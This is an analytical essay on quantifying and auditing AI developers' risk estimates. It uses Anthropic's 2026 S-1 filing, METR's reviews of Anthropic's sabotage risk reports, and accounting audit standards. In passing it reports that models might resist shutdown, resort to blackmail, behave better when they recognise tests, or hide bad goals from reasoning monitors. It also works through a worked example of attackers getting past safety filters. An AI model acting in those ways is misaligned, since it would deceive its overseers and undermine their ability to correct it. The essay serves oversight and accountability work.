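Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, illustrates what companies write when the law rewards warnings. The filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An earlier draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the company's business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

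Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail. It also told investors that its assessments are limited because models may recognise its tests and some capabilities may come to light only after release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic describes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as a judgement call.

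These are reasons for a wide range, but none of the warnings quoted in press coverage comes with a probability. The most serious warning applies if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or if the systems replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Readers don't learn how likely Anthropic thinks any of those conditions are, although the company already sells agents that work with considerable autonomy.

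The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year. His estimate does not contradict the "low" rating in Anthropic's August risk report, because he was considering the whole industry and models that nobody has built yet. But an investor who read both could not tell whether the company agreed with him.

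Securities law explains much of why companies list risks without saying how likely they are. The SEC requires companies to describe the main factors that make an investment risky, but not to estimate the probability of each. A company is liable to investors for a material misstatement or omission in the filing, even an honest one. Listing a risk protects the company from the charge that it left the risk out, while a probability would give investors something to dispute, so the safest approach legally is to list many possible risks without probabilities.

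The same filing shows that securities law can require more disclosure. Anthropic reported a loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, about $72 billion of which came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. If the accounting-estimates rule applies to that valuation, Anthropic has to explain how sensitive the valuation is to its assumptions, but no rule requires a similar explanation for the company's warning about human extinction.

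Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus. A disclosed range would fit well there.

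## Who sets the range and how it is audited

Anyone who produces a range for an AI model makes many small choices that readers never see, such as which test results to leave out and how skilled an attacker to assume. Developers currently make nearly all of these choices. An outside evaluator, a regulator or a panel of experts could make some of them instead, but each has its own weaknesses.

### Four arrangements

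| Who sets the range | Access to evidence | Expertise | Independence | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Strong on the model, weaker on attackers | None | The developer, under laws against misleading statements |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the developer shares | Strong on testing, but few staff | Depends on the contract and on who pays | The evaluator, mostly through its reputation |
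| A regulator that prescribes the method | As much as the law lets it demand | Usually behind the developers | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | The regulator for the method, the developer for the figures |
| An expert panel that publishes its own range | Mostly public information | Broad | High, if members have no ties to developers | Nobody in particular |

Only the developer knows about every test, including those that went badly. It also has the most to gain from reporting a low, narrow range.

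METR was an outside evaluator in its pilot study of the agents that four companies used internally. It formed its own view of the risk and reports that the companies had no right to approve the publication. But it depended on them for access to their internal models, and it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

A regulator can make ranges comparable. In its stress tests of large American banks, the Federal Reserve describes a severe recession and estimates each bank's losses with its own models. An AI regulator could similarly tell every developer which attackers to assume. But every developer could then make the same mistake. If the prescribed method doesn't account for attackers sharing techniques, every developer's range will be too low, and comparing the ranges won't reveal the error.

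A panel can publish its own range beside the developer's. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly collected specialists' estimates of epidemic risk without asking any developer to agree with them. Suppose a developer estimates that 2% to 15% of skilled attackers could get past its filters, and a panel estimates 5% to 40%. The developer would then have a specific disagreement to explain, whether it has evidence that the panel lacks or is too optimistic.

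These arrangements work better together. In the filter case, a regulator could define a "skilled attacker" and require a 90% range. The developer would publish the first estimate, and an outside evaluator would repeat the test. A panel would estimate how much harm successful attackers might do, because the developer has no special knowledge of that.

### How accountants audit an estimate

Auditors of American public companies follow PCAOB's *AS 2501*. The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets standards for those auditors and inspects their work. Many other countries use ISA 540, an international standard whose full text appears in AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019). The two standards offer an auditor the same three ways to test an estimate:

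1. Examine how the company produced it, including the method, the data and the assumptions.
2. Produce an independent estimate or range, and compare it with the company's figure.
3. Look at what has happened since the date of the estimate.

The auditor can use one or more of these. ISA 540 also requires the auditor to review how earlier estimates turned out, or how the company later revised them. This review is meant to help the auditor decide where to look for errors, not to fault past judgements that were appropriate given what the company knew at the time.

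At MQB, the fictional software publisher, an auditor can check the sales records and recalculate the estimate of returns. An auditor who signs the accounts in March can also count the copies returned in January and February. That count may be the best evidence, and it requires little judgement.

For important estimates, the American standard requires the auditor to understand how managers tested their assumptions against "other reasonably likely outcomes" that would have a material effect. The auditor must use this to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable or biased. The standard cites the SEC's 2003 guidance for the managers' duty to test their assumptions this way.

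Auditors also have to examine assumptions about what the company will do in future. They look at whether it has carried out earlier plans, whether it has written down its current ones and whether it can afford them. The same checks would be easy to apply to AI risk estimates. If an estimate assumes that the developer will fix newly discovered holes in its filters within a day, an auditor could check how long the last twenty fixes took.

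Auditors find estimates difficult to audit even with a detailed standard. IAASB (2026), the board responsible for ISA 540, says that inspectors repeatedly criticised audit work on estimates before the board revised the standard. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. An auditor of AI risk estimates who reads "2% to 15%" before starting work could do the same, so it would be safer to produce the independent range first.

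### An audit of the filter estimate

In the filter case, the developer's limit is a 10% success rate among skilled attackers. Suppose it based its estimate on 50 hired testers, 3 of whom (6%) succeeded. An exact binomial calculation gives a 90% interval of 1.7% to 14.8%, which the developer rounds to 2% to 15%.

The auditor first checks the records and finds that the developer hired 52 testers but left two successful ones out of its estimate because they used a trick it has since blocked. With those two included, 5 of the 52 testers succeeded, which is just under 10%, with a range of 4% to 19%. Excluding them might be fair if the fix works, but the developer never asked anyone to try to get around it.

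Next, the auditor hires 40 testers of its own, and 6 of them (15%) get through, with a 90% range of about 7% to 27%. In a financial audit, if the company's figure falls outside a well-supported range of reasonable estimates, the auditor treats the distance to the nearest end as a misstatement. Here, the misstatement would be about one percentage point, the difference between the company's 6% and the low end of 7%.

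The gap between the two groups of testers could be due to chance, which would produce one at least this large about 18% of the time even if the groups were equally skilled and faced equally strong filters. A wide range makes it easier for a company's figure to pass, so it matters that the PCAOB standard limits an auditor's range to reasonable outcomes supported by enough evidence.

Somebody might post a method for getting past the filters two months after release. Under the accounting rule, later events matter only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate, so the auditor tries the method on the version the developer released. If it works, the filters were vulnerable from the start, but the auditor still doesn't know what share of attackers would have found the vulnerability.

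Finally, the auditor looks for bias. ISA 540 gives the example of managers who choose the most favourable end of the reasonable range for every assumption. Suppose the developer accepts that real attackers could be more likely to succeed than its testers for three reasons: they share tricks (1 to 2 times as likely), have more time (1 to 1.5 times) and have better tools (1 to 1.5 times). If it uses 1 for all three, its estimate stays at 6%. The midpoints would multiply the estimate by 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 2.3, and raise it to 14%. Each choice of 1 is defensible, but together they move the best guess from above the 10% limit to below it.

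| Step | Data the auditor may lack | Method nobody has agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the method and data | Records of tests that the developer abandoned | Who counts as a skilled attacker, and when a result can be left out |
| Build an independent range | Enough skilled testers who haven't already worked for the developer | How to judge two ranges that partly overlap |
| Check later events | The number of people who tried and failed | How to separate new kinds of attack from weaknesses present at release |
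| Review past estimates | Several earlier models that faced the same test | How large or regular an error has to be before it counts as bias |

This estimate is among the easier ones to audit, because someone can rerun the test. For the chance of an engineered epidemic, the auditor could check the arithmetic and the experts' qualifications, but would have no test to repeat and probably no later event to check. Accountants face a milder version of this problem. ISA 540 recognises that some estimates have no outcome useful to the auditor and others depend on events that develop over a long time. In both cases, the auditor has to rely on the first two approaches.

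### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

The closest existing practice is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In each review, METR examined Anthropic's evidence and said whether it agreed with the verbal rating, but it didn't produce a numerical range.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covered the risk, discussed in Anthropic's February report, that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research.

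| Review | What METR had access to | Verdict | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written and spoken answers, one employee interview | Agreed that the risk was very low | The models might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing, and might behave better because they recognised tests |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Opus 4.6 might recognise tests, and there was little evidence of the most it could do |
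| May 2026 | Unpublished supplement with an internal review, monitoring results and details of a staff survey | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report had shown it | The survey was too weak, and Anthropic had overlooked large accelerations short of full automation |

The first review shows how much an outsider can learn by asking. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not pressured the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Such pressure might teach a model to conceal its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

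METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, to look for contradictions. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. An auditor would treat both as gaps in the evidence, even if everything Anthropic said was true.

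According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with METR and its internal reviewers, and chose to publish without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

### Sixteen employees

A staff survey that appears in both 2026 reviews shows why the form of an estimate matters. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it, and reported that none thought so.

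In March, METR pointed out that this somewhat overstated the result. Three employees had initially said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and people may give a more reassuring answer when their employer questions them again.

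By May, METR had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative. The accurate result was that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Fifteen such answers can't support a conclusion that the risk is "very low", however honest the employees were. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. Anthropic could then have published the spread of answers as a range.

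METR also objected that the survey's title and wording suggested its purpose was to rule the capability out. METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. It also criticised Anthropic for reasoning as though only full automation mattered. If AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously.

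METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In an accountant's terms, the company's process failed the first kind of check, but METR's tests and the months of public use, which are the second and third kinds, supported the estimate.

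This is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion, and METR was right to grade the evidence and the conclusion separately. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have left out the more useful finding. But nobody had the evidence from months of public use when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### Checking redactions

Anthropic removes some passages from its public reports to protect commercial secrets or avoid helping attackers. Readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed their minds, so Anthropic let METR read the unredacted versions and comment. METR asked four questions:

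- How much did Anthropic remove, and what kind of information was it?
- Did the reasons it gave match what was there?
- Was the balance between secrecy and the public's interest reasonable?
- Did any of the missing material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

In October 2025, METR found that the redactions were small, correctly marked and, on balance, justified. But it asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how the models differed in capability, and Anthropic added a description to the public version.

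The March report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was just commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should have mentioned operational security as well. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the five redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

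In May, by contrast, METR had no marked passages to assess. The section it reviewed relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic had summarised or left out from the start. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that material. A developer can therefore pass a check of its redactions while keeping most of its evidence private.

The auditor could report how redacted evidence affects a published range. For example, it might say that the redacted tests support the published range of 2% to 15%, or that the upper end would be 22% without them. Readers would learn how much they were taking on trust without seeing anything that helped an attacker.

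Anthropic also checked METR's own reviews before publication. In 2025, the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information but that METR's conclusions would not need its approval, and Anthropic made no changes. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. In May, Anthropic asked for no redactions.

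For both 2026 reviews, however, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR wants to limit future company checks to redactions. That would be an important improvement, because all three reviews agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. Anthropic may have been right each time, but readers would have more confidence in that record if the company had been unable to block an unfavourable review.

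METR also published two versions of each 2026 review. The first reviewed the report as METR had received it, and the second took Anthropic's corrections into account. METR recommended reading the first. In the second version of the May review, METR dropped the miscounted survey answer from its list of criticisms and described it only in a footnote and an appendix.

### Levels of assurance

METR's reviews each covered one document or part of one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system in which independent auditors get secure access to private information and examine a company as a whole. The auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good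 industry practice.

Because some audits are much deeper than others, the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels.

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely fairly heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly draw conclusions about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information, depends less on the company's word and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
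- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take much less for granted. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Readers could use the level to judge what an auditor's approval of a range means. At a low level, the auditor of the filter estimate might recalculate the interval from the 50 results the developer supplied and never learn about the two missing testers. An auditor with access to payment records and staff would probably find out about them. Ruling out a secret second test with much worse results would require something close to AAL-4.

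Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions stop holding, because a developer can change a model or its filters within days. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a new release or a serious incident. Under the same approach, the audit of "2% to 15%" could state which version of the filters it covers and expire when the developer replaces them.

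Staff from several organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the proposal. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but they stand to gain from more auditing. The proposal partly addresses this by calling for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Is there anything to audit yet?

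Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions.

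She argues that the field first needs far more concrete evidence. Companies should produce and publish it, and outside evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists do, not just review the company's own argument. The evaluators should also publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge the quality of the evaluators' work. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

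Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra about how much publication can achieve. They argue that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. Cotra accepts that secrecy and limited staff time will prevent complete openness. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

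Her objection is weaker for the filter estimate than for loss of control. Unlike the word "low", "2% to 15% of skilled attackers, within one week, for this version" is precise enough to test, so an auditor can start work now. But adding numbers to a vague claim doesn't make it testable. If a developer published "0.01% to 1%" for the chance of losing control of its models, an auditor could check the arithmetic and the quotations from experts, but would have no accepted way to tell whether the range was right. In that case, it would be more useful for the developer to publish the evidence and for several outside groups to publish their own ranges.

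The May review supports both sides. METR found the miscounted answer only because Anthropic showed it private material, as Brundage and colleagues would expect. But the main weakness was that the survey never asked for a precise enough answer, which even perfect access couldn't fix.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it has a lot of influence over the auditor, even if it never asks for a favour. Audits of US public companies have the same problem because the company pays. The law limits this influence by requiring that a committee of independent directors hire the auditor, that the lead partner be replaced after five years, and that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect the work.

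Brundage and colleagues suggest similar protections for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits, and it still needs companies to invite it back.

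Deciding whether to have an audit matters as much as choosing the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to help it keep to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so. If audits happen only on request, nobody may request one when the findings are likely to be awkward.

Auditors also appear in state bills, including Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would have given developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to seek the easiest one, so the scheme would have depended on the attorney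 general removing lenient certifiers.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted reports of misconduct. It would also have restricted auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. Registration would help people find out who had approved a range, but the developer could still choose and pay that person.

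There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

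AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because very few organisations can test a frontier model and some of them already work closely with particular developers. The fund would help most with estimates like the filter range, where a second team can repeat the test and expose an auditor who approved the wrong number.
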